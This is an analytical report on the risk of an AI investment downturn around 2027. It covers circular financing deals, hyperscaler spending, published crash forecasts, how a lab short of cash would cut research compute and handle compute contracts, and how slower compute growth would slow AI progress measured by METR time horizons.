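The main criticism is that these deals make demand look stronger than it is. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, but nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. If the lab then finds enough customers, the investment pays off. If it doesn't, the chipmaker loses the value of its investment and its future sales to the lab. Critics point to similar deals between internet and telecom companies in 1999. Transformer also warns that AI companies owe each other so much that the failure of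 one could cause others to fail, and notes that Oracle's deal with OpenAI reportedly requires $100 billion of extra borrowing over four years.

*Commodification of Intelligence* (Gryc, 2026) gives the best defence of these deals, comparing them to the way commodity companies pay for mines and pipelines. A company that wants to drill for oil often can't borrow enough on its own. An oil trader promises to buy its output at a set price, and may also buy some of its shares. A bank then lends to the company because it can count on the company having revenue. Japanese trading houses have financed projects like this since the 1960s. More recently, the US Department of War agreed to pay the mining company MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for its magnet materials for ten years.

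Gryc thinks this works for AI because computing capacity has become interchangeable. One data center full of Nvidia chips is much like another, so if the first customer fails, the owner can find another customer. SpaceX, for example, rents out its Colossus data centers for over $2 billion a month. Nvidia sometimes promises to buy a young cloud company's capacity if nobody else will, and with a $1 trillion backlog of orders, Nvidia can expect to resell or use that capacity.

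This is a good answer to the objection that circular deals are suspicious in themselves, but it responds less well to the worry about a downturn. The oil trader is a customer of the oil company and has its own buyers all over the world. Nvidia is mainly a supplier, so its guarantee resembles one from a company that makes drilling rigs. Nvidia can keep its promise easily while chips are scarce, but the promise would become expensive when every other owner was also looking for tenants. Oil in the ground also doesn't lose a third of its value while the owner waits for a better price, as chips can. Gryc accepts that some circular deals don't fit the comparison and could end in "awful surprises" for the companies or the whole sector.

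It therefore matters how much of the money eventually comes from customers outside the circle. Anthropic now gets a great deal of its money from such customers, but a young cloud company with one large tenant and an Nvidia guarantee may get very little.

### Whether the hyperscalers would cut

If lenders did pull back, the hyperscalers could keep building with their own profits. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have already committed more than $3 trillion to data centers and related costs over the coming years, according to 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026). Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion of that, almost eight times its commitments a year earlier, and Meta for more than $800 billion.

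These contracts make a collapse in 2027 unlikely, but a smaller cut is still possible. They include rent and energy, which companies may pay for over many years, and a company can keep paying rent on a finished building while ordering fewer new chips.

The hyperscalers can also afford to keep spending under pressure to stop. Greenstein recalls that before the AI boom they had so much idle cash that economists wondered why they didn't return it to shareholders. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg can decide to keep spending whatever other shareholders want. But Meta's plan in October to issue new shares suggests its own cash no longer covers everything it wants to build.

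*AI Capex Arms Race* compares the position of companies building AI infrastructure to a leveraged buyout, in which investors borrow heavily to buy a company and hope that its earnings will repay the debt. Such a deal goes wrong if earnings disappoint, borrowing becomes more expensive, or the payoff takes too long. The comparison exaggerates the danger for Google and Microsoft, which can fund much of their building from other businesses, but it fits Oracle much better.

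They have not cut spending so far. The four largest spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier and 22% more than in the second quarter. Fitzgerald puts their total for the first nine months at over $515 billion, so their full-year forecasts leave roughly $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, about the same as in the third. If they stick to those forecasts, growth will pause. They may well spend more, since they raised their forecasts substantially between January and July.

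Cancelled projects are weaker evidence of a fall in funding than they appear to be. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all dropped multibillion-dollar data centers because of local opposition, and Oracle and OpenAI reportedly gave up an expansion near Abilene, Texas. FutureSearch mostly attributes these cancellations to problems with permits, power and equipment, because forecasts of how much the hyperscalers will build for themselves in North America have changed by only about 1%.

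On this evidence, spending will most likely grow more slowly in 2027, by about a quarter, as UBS expected. UBS made that forecast before the autumn sell-off, so a lower figure wouldn't be surprising. Spending would probably fall only if several hyperscalers lost confidence at the same time.

### What probability forecasters give

Published estimates of the chance of an AI crash run from 4% to 90%. The forecasters are mostly answering different questions.

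The lowest estimate for a long period comes from an AI governance researcher, who in March 2023 gave a 5% chance that yearly global AI investment would fall by at least half by 2030. The researcher's main reason was that earlier AI winters followed systems that didn't work well, whereas many people were already using the new ones.

The highest estimate comes from Remmelt's *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*. He changed the estimate six times in seven months. He began at 80% in August 2024, rose to 90%, returned to 80%, then dropped to 40% when he saw how much influence technology leaders had gained over the US government. By March 2025 he had raised it to 70%, partly because Microsoft had cancelled data center deals. His updates are honest, but an estimate that changes this much in response to ordinary news isn't very precise.

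In *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds*, Remmelt (2025) also looked for someone to bet against him, at odds that imply a 12.5% chance of a crash within a year. He noticed that even this was far from the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus, which used a stricter definition, and wondered whether he should have asked for longer odds. In May, Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader, agreed to bet against him at odds that imply a 16.7% chance, with the revenue thresholds described earlier. Abramovitch put the chance of a crash at about 4%, mostly from accidents such as a fraud at one of the companies.

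Prediction markets let people trade on whether an event will happen, so the price works as a probability. Manifold, which uses play money, has had several questions about AI. *AI bubble pops in 2026?* depends on share prices. *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?* resolves yes only if three major news outlets call a lasting downturn an AI crash or something similar. A third is only about whether economists will agree that markets greatly overvalued AI companies at some point this decade.

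Polymarket traders bet real money on whether there would be an AI "industry downturn" by the end of 2026. Their bets implied a 20.4% chance in June, according to CryptoSlate's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* (2026), and a 6% chance in October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026).

A 20% chance over six months implies a much higher yearly risk than a 20% chance over five years. The last column of the table makes the forecasts comparable by converting each probability p over t years into a yearly probability, 1 − (1 − p)^(1/t), assuming the risk is the same every year.

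| Forecast | Made in | What has to happen | Deadline | Probability | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance researcher | March 2023 | Yearly AI investment falls by at least half | 2030 | 5% | Under 1% |
| Remmelt's highest, in *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* | October 2024 | Large fall in investment and share crash, for three months | August 2029 | 90% | 38% |
| Remmelt's lowest | February 2025 | The same | August 2029 | 40% | 11% |
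| Remmelt's latest | March 2025 | The same | August 2029 | 70% | 24% |
| Odds offered by Remmelt | April 2025 | A crash, not yet defined | One year | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Odds agreed by Remmelt and Marcus | May 2025 | Two of three revenue figures fall below set thresholds | End of 2026 | 16.7% | 10% |
| Marcus's own estimate | May 2025 | The same | End of 2026 | 4% | 2% |
| Manifold | Spring 2026 | Large fall in technology shares | End of 2026 | 25% | About 30% |
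| Manifold | Spring 2026 | Major news outlets report an AI crash | End of 2027 | 39% | About 25% |
| Manifold | Spring 2026 | Economists agree that AI companies were overvalued | 2030 | 65% | Not comparable |
| Polymarket, from CryptoSlate | June 2026 | AI industry downturn | End of 2026 | 20.4% | 34% |
| Polymarket, from 24/7 Wall St. | October 2026 | The same | End of 2026 | 6% | 24% |
| FutureSearch | August 2026 | Significant pullback in AI capex | End of 2026 | 13% | 31% |

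Much of the disagreement disappears when the forecasts are converted to yearly rates, as in the last column. Most forecasts with a loose definition, such as a fall in share prices or a verdict by the press, are between 24% and 34% a year. Forecasts that require total investment to halve or the labs' revenue to collapse are about 10% a year or lower. Polymarket's price fell from 20.4% to 6%, mostly because less of the year was left. With no change in the yearly risk, it would still have fallen to 9%.

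Remmelt's forecasts are the clearest comparison because the same person made them all. In April 2025 he guessed that there was a 40% chance of a crash that year, by his own sense of what counts as a crash. In May he gave about 25% for the revenue thresholds in the bet, and eleven days later he lowered that to one in eight. The bet allowed an extra year, which should have raised his probability, but it fell by more than half because he expected investors to leave while customers kept paying.

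Remmelt and Marcus had tried to bet on investment instead, but they couldn't agree on a measure. Marcus worried that one huge funding round could distort the total. Remmelt worried that Anthropic's executives would refuse to sell shares at a lower valuation, much as homeowners in a housing slump refuse to sell until the bank forces them.

The short-term figures are the least reliable. Polymarket's question had only 235 traders and about $85,000 at stake in June, and its rules didn't clearly define a downturn. Much of FutureSearch's 13% estimate came from the chance that someone would read the rules too literally and count a few cancelled data centers as a pullback. The rest came from the chance that trouble in credit markets would make hyperscalers cut their plans in October, but the hyperscalers didn't cut them.

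All these forecasts were also made before the worst of the sell-off, which may be enough to settle the Manifold question about 2026. That question can resolve as "yes" if the Nasdaq 100 falls 15% within three months and major financial media blame a burst AI bubble. The index briefly fell further than that in November, so the answer may depend on whether the media blamed a bubble.

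## What a lab cuts when money runs short

A lab that can't raise new money has to live on its revenue and cash reserves. Most of its cuts would probably be to research compute, which is usually its largest cost and can be partly reduced within months. Long contracts for computing capacity are much harder to get out of.

### Budget and runway

A lab's budget can be written as one line:

yearly result = revenue − inference − research compute − staff and other running costs − contracted payments for capacity it isn't using

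If the result is negative, the lab is using up its cash. Its runway is how long the cash lasts at that rate:

runway = cash ÷ yearly loss

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill was $8.945 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments*). The company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), which leaves about $6.5 billion, or 73%, for research. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) also puts the share spent on serving customers at under a third. Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research compute alone, but that is more than the whole bill, so the figure probably includes researchers' pay and other costs.

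In 2025, research took only about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending, based on Epoch AI's figures of $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for inference. So Anthropic began to bring in cash while research was taking a larger share of its compute. It did this by selling more, so its experience is little guide to how a lab would cope if it had to cut spending.

### A failed funding round

Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a year. It spends $4 billion on inference, $9 billion on research compute, and $3 billion on staff and everything else, so it loses $6 billion a year. It has $6 billion in cash, enough to last 12 months. It was about to raise $20 billion, but the investors pull out.

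1. The lab freezes hiring and gives 90 days' notice on a third of its research chips, which it rents on short terms. It goes on paying for them until the notice runs out, and uses up $1.5 billion of its cash in the meantime.
2. In month 3 the rentals end, which saves $3 billion a year. Lower running costs save another $0.5 billion.
3. In month 6 the lab moves chips that cost $2 billion a year from research to inference. Customers buy everything the chips can produce at the old price, and revenue rises by $5 billion a year.
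4. In month 12 a data center opens that the lab ordered two years earlier. The lab owes $4 billion a year for it, whether or not it has any use for it.

| $ billion a year, except cash | Round fails | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Inference | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Research compute | 9 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Staff and other running costs | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
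| New data center | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Result | −6 | −2.5 | +2.5 | −1.5 |
| Cash on hand | 6 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Runway | 12 months | 22 months | No limit | 41 months |

The lab survives, with less than half of its old research compute. But the table assumes customers buy all the extra inference. If they buy only half of it, the lab breaks even in month 6, and from month 12 it has just under a year of money left. If they buy none of it, the lab has about five months of money left once the data center opens.

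Job cuts would help fairly little. Even if the lab halved its spending on staff and other running costs, it would save $1.5 billion a year, equal to a sixth of its original spending on research compute.

### Moving chips from research to inference

Some people who follow the labs' finances think a lab could become profitable within weeks to months by doing what the invented lab did in month 6. They argue that labs already make money serving customers, with gross margins of 50 to 70%, and lose money overall only because they are growing, which means paying for research compute on the scale of next year's business out of this year's revenue.

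At a gross margin m, each dollar of inference brings in 1/(1 − m) dollars of revenue, which is $2.50 at a margin of 60%. Moving chips leaves the total compute bill unchanged, so all the new revenue goes towards closing the loss:

research compute to move = yearly loss × (1 − m)

Anthropic could easily have closed its operating loss of $0.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Even at a margin of 50%, it would have needed to move only $0.35 billion of compute from research to serving customers, about 5% of what it used for research.

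OpenAI is in a very different position. If half of its $50 billion compute budget for 2026 goes to research, as in 2025, it has about $25 billion of research compute. To make up the $45 billion of cash it may burn this year, it would have to move $13.5 billion of that compute to serving customers at a margin of 70%, or $22.5 billion at a margin of 50%. Either way, it would need $45 billion of extra revenue, nearly doubling its sales at a time when they have stopped growing. It could reassign the chips in weeks, but it is unlikely to find the customers that fast.

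Demand was much less of a problem in the spring. Axios' *AI's compute wars* describes Anthropic's paying customers running into usage limits and outages because the company was short of servers. A May analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page found demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, growing much faster than supply. A lab with unmet demand can sell extra inference immediately. Otherwise it has to cut prices, and existing customers will want the lower price too. If the invented lab cut its prices by 20%, it would lose $2 billion a year on its existing business.

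The chips also have to suit both training and serving, and most of them probably do. Axios reports that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, which suggests that some of its chips switch between the two every day. Reinforcement learning is especially similar to serving, because the model spends much of the time generating answers. A company can also rent its chips to another lab. SpaceX's lab used the Colossus 1 data center for its own models, and SpaceX now rents all of it to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX owns those buildings, though, and a lab that rents its chips may not be allowed to sublet them.

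Rivals are a bigger worry. When Anthropic limited usage at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits. A lab that cut half of its research could also lose customers to rivals a year later, when its models had fallen behind. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can leave with little or no notice.

A downturn that hit every lab would reduce this danger, because rivals would cut research too. But they would also move chips to inference, and the extra supply would lower prices. The plan works best for a lab that is short of money while its customers and the rest of the industry are doing well.

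### Contracts for compute

Moving chips to inference doesn't reduce what the lab pays for them. To pay less, it has to cancel contracts, which labs sign long before they know how many customers they will have. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute, and that a company that did so could go bankrupt if demand fell short. He has also accused unnamed rivals of taking too much risk. In February he said Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of them. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, taekim expected Anthropic to regret this policy.

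Anthropic has since become much less cautious. By November 10 it had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year from September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) looked at $630 billion of these deals in the original filing and found that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of them. As of June, its customers had promised it only about $10.8 billion of future business, 15% of the $70.7 billion due in the first year. Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

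Labs can't easily insist on more flexible terms, because data center owners rely on these contracts to borrow. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). If Anthropic could leave at any time, lenders would charge the owners more or refuse to lend, and some of the data centers wouldn't be built.

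Anthropic has some room to cut. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found that $213.8 billion of its arrangements were conditional or could be ended early. In a downturn, its most useful contracts would be the two with SpaceX, which cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can end them on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could be out of one by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. Ending both would save about $37 billion a year. But SpaceX could also take the capacity away before Anthropic's replacements are ready.

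Anthropic also has about $250 billion in cash after its share sale. That would cover the first year's $70.7 billion more than three times over, even if the company had no customers.

The years to 2030 would be harder. If revenue stayed at $67 billion a year, Anthropic would take in about $285 billion by the end of 2030. Together with its cash, that would cover the $451.6 billion and leave around $20 billion a year for staff and everything else, roughly what it spends on them now. If revenue halved, Anthropic would fall about $145 billion short. Either way, it would owe another $449 billion after 2030.

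Growth would have to slow a lot for revenue to stay flat, but compute costs have recently been growing faster than revenue. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's compute bill rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter to nearly $10 billion in the third, while its revenue rose by 45%. Its revenue per dollar of compute therefore fell from $2.08 to about $1.70. Tully reports that Anthropic is also starting to buy some of its own chips. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data center's cost, and a lab that has paid for them up front can't get the money back by giving notice on a contract.

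A lab in serious trouble could ask its suppliers for more time to pay, and many would probably agree. Microsoft, for example, would lose a large customer and an investment if it forced OpenAI into bankruptcy. A neocloud that has to repay its own lenders couldn't wait as long.

### What happens to pretraining

Cancelling the next big training run would save relatively little, since final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

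Most of that tenth went to one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $400 million. The $5 billion total is also uncertain. It comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which listed $1 billion as one year's share of research compute costs spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion.

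The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives a similar cost of about $500 million per run, with future runs projected to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. More recent figures suggest that costs have spread out. If OpenAI spends $25 billion on research compute this year and a tenth still goes to final runs, those runs will cost $2.5 billion in total.

Anthropic's runs seem to be much cheaper. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Denain and Wu convert operations into dollars like this:

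cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An H800, a version of the H100 made for China, can do 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. If training achieves 15 to 35% of that speed and a chip costs $1.50 to $3 an hour, 10^26 operations cost between $120 million and $560 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so a run with a lot of it would cost more. Even $560 million is under 9% of what Anthropic spent on research compute in half a year. "Most" models stayed under the limit, but the largest could be well above it, so $1 billion runs may already exist.

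A lab short of money therefore has a choice about pretraining. Suppose the invented lab had planned to spend $0.9 billion of its $9 billion research budget on final runs. If that budget fell to $4 billion, the lab could still pay for the runs in full, but it would have to cut the rest of its research spending by 62%. The rest pays for the experiments that show which ideas are worth a full run, so cutting it would make the final runs riskier.

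A lab could reduce that gamble by copying its competitors. Denain and Wu suggest that labs behind the frontier can skip some experiments because they learn what has worked elsewhere from publications and rumors, or train on data generated by better models. If so, these labs should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, so the evidence is weak. Copying also works only while someone else still pays for the experiments.

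Keeping the old pretrained model and improving it with more post-training is cheaper than pretraining a new one. OpenAI did this in 2024 with its o-series reasoning models, and Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took 1 to 30% of the compute used to train the underlying models. OpenAI also used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although it had usually increased training compute about a hundredfold with each generation. Epoch AI treats GPT-5 as an exception and expected larger runs to return, but GPT-5 shows that a leading lab can release a major model without a larger training run, even when money is plentiful.

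Post-training can produce many of the improvements that customers notice. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. It probably takes a larger share of training compute now than it did in 2024, so a lab that cut pretraining and kept post-training would save less than it would have then.

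A big pretraining run also ties up chips that the lab could use to serve paying customers. At a gross margin of 60%, the chips that trained GPT-4.5 could have brought in about $1 billion from customers, if there had been enough demand. For a lab with a year of cash left, that lost revenue may matter more than the cost of the run. The lab would most likely postpone its next big pretraining run and use its remaining research compute for post-training and small experiments, which would leave its later models somewhat worse than they would otherwise have been.

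### Cheap compute after a bust

After a bust, the owners of chips that were already installed would still want to rent them out, because any price above the running cost is better than leaving them idle. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of capacity ran the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or 1.1 kilowatts for each. If electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, powering each one costs about 9 cents an hour, compared with a typical rental price of around $2. Staff, repairs and rent add to the running cost, but prices could still fall a long way before owners switched their chips off.

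Something similar happened to the telecom companies' fiber-optic cable after the bust of 2001. In 2002 well under a tenth of it was in use. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt that year, and a Singaporean company later bought most of the company for $250 million. The price of sending data over long distances collapsed. By 2005 Google was buying unused fiber, and the cheap capacity helped online video grow.

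Fiber could sit unused until customers came because the glass lasts for decades and costs very little to leave in the ground. Its capacity even grew in the meantime, because engineers learned to send more colors of light down the same strand by installing new equipment at each end.

Chips lose their value much faster. New AI chips give about 30% more computing per dollar each year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a new chip offers 2.2 times as much computing per dollar as a three-year-old one, and 3.7 times as much as a five-year-old one. An owner who waited five years for demand to return would have to rent out the old chips at about a quarter of the original rate, if they still worked. They would also use more electricity than new chips for the same work, so at some point scrapping them would be cheaper.

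The supply of cheap compute would probably last a few years, because most of the chips would be young. The world's AI computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of the year. If growth in 2026 was similarly fast, the chips would be about as new in a 2027 bust. The buildings and their power connections, like fiber, last longer. Global Data Center Hub notes that some of Anthropic's power deals run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, so a later owner could fill the same buildings with better chips.

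Cheap compute would help the labs that were free to buy it, and a small lab with some cash and no commitments could do very well. A lab with long contracts would keep paying the old price while a competitor rented similar chips for a fraction of it. Anthropic could end its contract with SpaceX and rent elsewhere, but it would still be bound by most of its other contracts.

A struggling lab also can't count on both cheap compute and a quick profit from moving its chips to inference. Compute gets cheap when demand for it is weak, and the lab would then struggle to sell extra inference. Strong demand for inference would keep compute expensive. The market was closer to this in May, when Epoch AI found that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% this year.

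## How far slower compute growth would slow AI progress

A lab with less research compute would still improve its models, but more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that AI progress slows in proportion to compute growth. If research compute grows half as fast, so does the length of the tasks that AI can complete. AI systems now do a growing share of the research, so the slowdown would probably be smaller, perhaps a third instead of a half. A long freeze in funding could still delay AI by years.

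### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

Whitfill and colleagues measure progress by the time horizon, a metric from the nonprofit METR. METR gives AI models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% time horizon is shorter, because it has to succeed four times out of five.

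Time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, and the growth has sped up. METR first found that they doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, it put the doubling time at 6.5 months for the whole period but only 4.3 months since 2023 (METR, 2026). METR published its newest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the doubling time had fallen to 3.6 months by then, and models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

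Time horizons grew faster than some specialists expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, a researcher now at METR, recalls predicting in January that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave it only about a one in five chance of passing 40 hours, roughly a work week.

The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although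 both are tenfold increases. That matters less for current models, whose time horizons passed 30 minutes long ago.

Time horizons also exaggerate how much AI can do in a real job. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's benchmark with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A forecast of when AI will be able to do month-long tasks therefore applies to benchmark tasks, and it may be much longer before AI can do a month of ordinary research unaided.

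### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues start from two ingredients of a better model, training compute and algorithms. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so the two multiply:

time horizon = F(A × C)

Here C is training compute, A is the quality of the algorithms, and F is an unknown function. Doubling the quality of the algorithms has the same effect as doubling the training compute.

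They then assume that labs improve their algorithms by running experiments, and that nothing limits this except experimental compute, E:

yearly improvement in A = constant × A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The exponent λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as the algorithms improve. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the algorithms eventually improve at λ/β times that rate. If compute stops growing, the algorithms keep improving, but more and more slowly.

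The last step uses history. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Whitfill and colleagues infer that F is a power law, which means that each doubling of A × C lengthens the time horizon by the same factor. If training and experiments keep the same shares of research compute, the result is:

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

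These growth rates are logarithmic, so halving the rate of something that quadruples every year means that it doubles every year instead.

The paper estimates γ at about 0.45 and, from earlier work on OpenAI, λ/β at about 0.95. With the same algorithms, ten times the training compute would make the time horizon 2.8 times longer. Ten times the research compute would make it 7.7 times longer once the algorithms had caught up, because the extra compute would also be used for experiments. The title of a LessWrong post, *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of*, gives a figure between these two. Someone in the discussion there warns that the slope will change as labs use more of their compute for reinforcement learning.

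For example, going from 8-hour tasks (a working day) to 167-hour tasks (a working month) is a 21-fold increase, or about 4.4 doublings.

| Doubling time before the slowdown | Time needed at the old compute growth | Time needed if compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's original estimate) | 31 months | 61 months |
| 4.3 months (January 2026, since 2023) | 19 months | 38 months |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 16 months | 32 months |

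The wait doubles in every row, which adds 31 months at the original pace but only 16 at the newest one. A given slowdown causes a shorter delay if AI is improving faster when funding runs short.

### Evidence for the formula

To test the power law, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that differed in training compute but not in algorithms, so they used two families that come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If the law holds, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. They fitted one shared slope to 30 data points and got an R-squared of 0.906. A value of 1 would mean that every family and benchmark had the same slope, with no scatter.

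The line levels off somewhat for the largest models. This may be because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same data, which left the biggest with less than it could have used. Correcting for this raised the R-squared to 0.949.

These fits are good, but they support only the link between training compute and time horizon when the algorithms stay the same. They don't show that experimental compute limits progress in algorithms. The historical record doesn't show this either, because OpenAI's staff was also growing by about 60% a year, and the record can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of staff.

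The paper's estimate of how fast algorithms improve is also uncertain. The central figure is 3.5 times a year, but the range is about 2 to 37 times.

### What has changed since the forecast

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, for their forecast. In those projections, OpenAI's compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. They forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because AI reaches that milestone later and more of the wait falls in the years of slower compute growth.

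The forecast's dates are now badly out of date, as AI reached week-long tasks before the projected slowdown began. If AI's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months from a work week in November 2026, it would reach month-long tasks at 50% reliability in mid-2027. Even if the growth rate halved immediately, AI would get there in early 2028, about five years before the forecast date. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed diminishing returns to compute, the projected delay to week-long tasks was seven years instead of two.

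OpenAI's projections are also out of date. The company hasn't slowed its spending on compute yet, but its flat revenue this autumn makes the spending projected for later years harder to pay for. OpenAI is no longer a good proxy for the frontier companies as a whole. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that their combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in 2026. Much of that growth came from Anthropic, which could keep buying compute if OpenAI had to stop.

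A missed date doesn't refute the formula, since the forecast partly depended on predicted spending. The acceleration is harder to reconcile with the formula. Time horizons now grow almost twice as fast as they did on the original trend, and strict proportionality would require compute to grow almost twice as fast too. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly tripled each year in 2024 and 2025, which is nowhere near double the old growth rate, so something else must have contributed to the acceleration.

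Reinforcement learning is one possible reason AI progress sped up. Labs used little compute for it at first, so they could increase that amount very quickly without a larger total budget. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took a sizable share of compute. By November it hadn't. The other possible reason is that AI has begun to speed up AI research.

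### AI systems as researchers

Whitfill and colleagues left research labor out of their main formula but added it in an appendix. They gave labor about two thirds of the weight in algorithmic progress and assumed OpenAI's staff would keep growing at 60% a year while compute growth halved. Growth in time horizons then fell by about 45% instead of 50%. Labor made little difference because labs add staff much more slowly than chips.

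AI can add research labor much faster than hiring can. If AI made a lab's research labor grow fivefold a year, the same appendix formula implies that halving compute growth would reduce the growth of time horizons by only about a third.

Growth that fast is now plausible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most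 of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than double the labor. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Progress comes from training compute and algorithms. If only the algorithms sped up, they must have improved two to three times as fast as before.
2. Better algorithms come from labor and experiments, in roughly equal parts. If only the labor increased, it must have increased by the square of that, or four to nine times.
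3. Ideas get harder to find when researchers use them up faster, so the figure by now may be about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12 times.

The second step assumes that experimental compute didn't also grow faster. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that it probably did. Researchers who can code ideas faster have more ideas to test, so their employer has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If both inputs grew by the same factor, compute accounts for 45% of the acceleration, and AI's share drops from 80% to 44%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but experiments use separate compute.

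Anthropic's accounts fit this fairly well, since it spent more on research compute in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. But its research compute was growing before AI sped anything up, and only growth above the earlier trend can explain an acceleration.

The dispute matters in a downturn because a lab short of money loses compute first. The hypothetical lab in the previous section cut its research compute from $9 billion to $4 billion a year. By Tadepalli's formula, its software progress would slow by about 31% if its labor stayed the same. To make up for the lost compute, it would need nearly twice the research labor. Hiring that many people would be hard, but AI could plausibly supply the labor, given how much it seems to have added at Anthropic in a year. But AI researchers also run on chips, and a lab that has just moved its chips to serving paying customers has fewer left for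 research.

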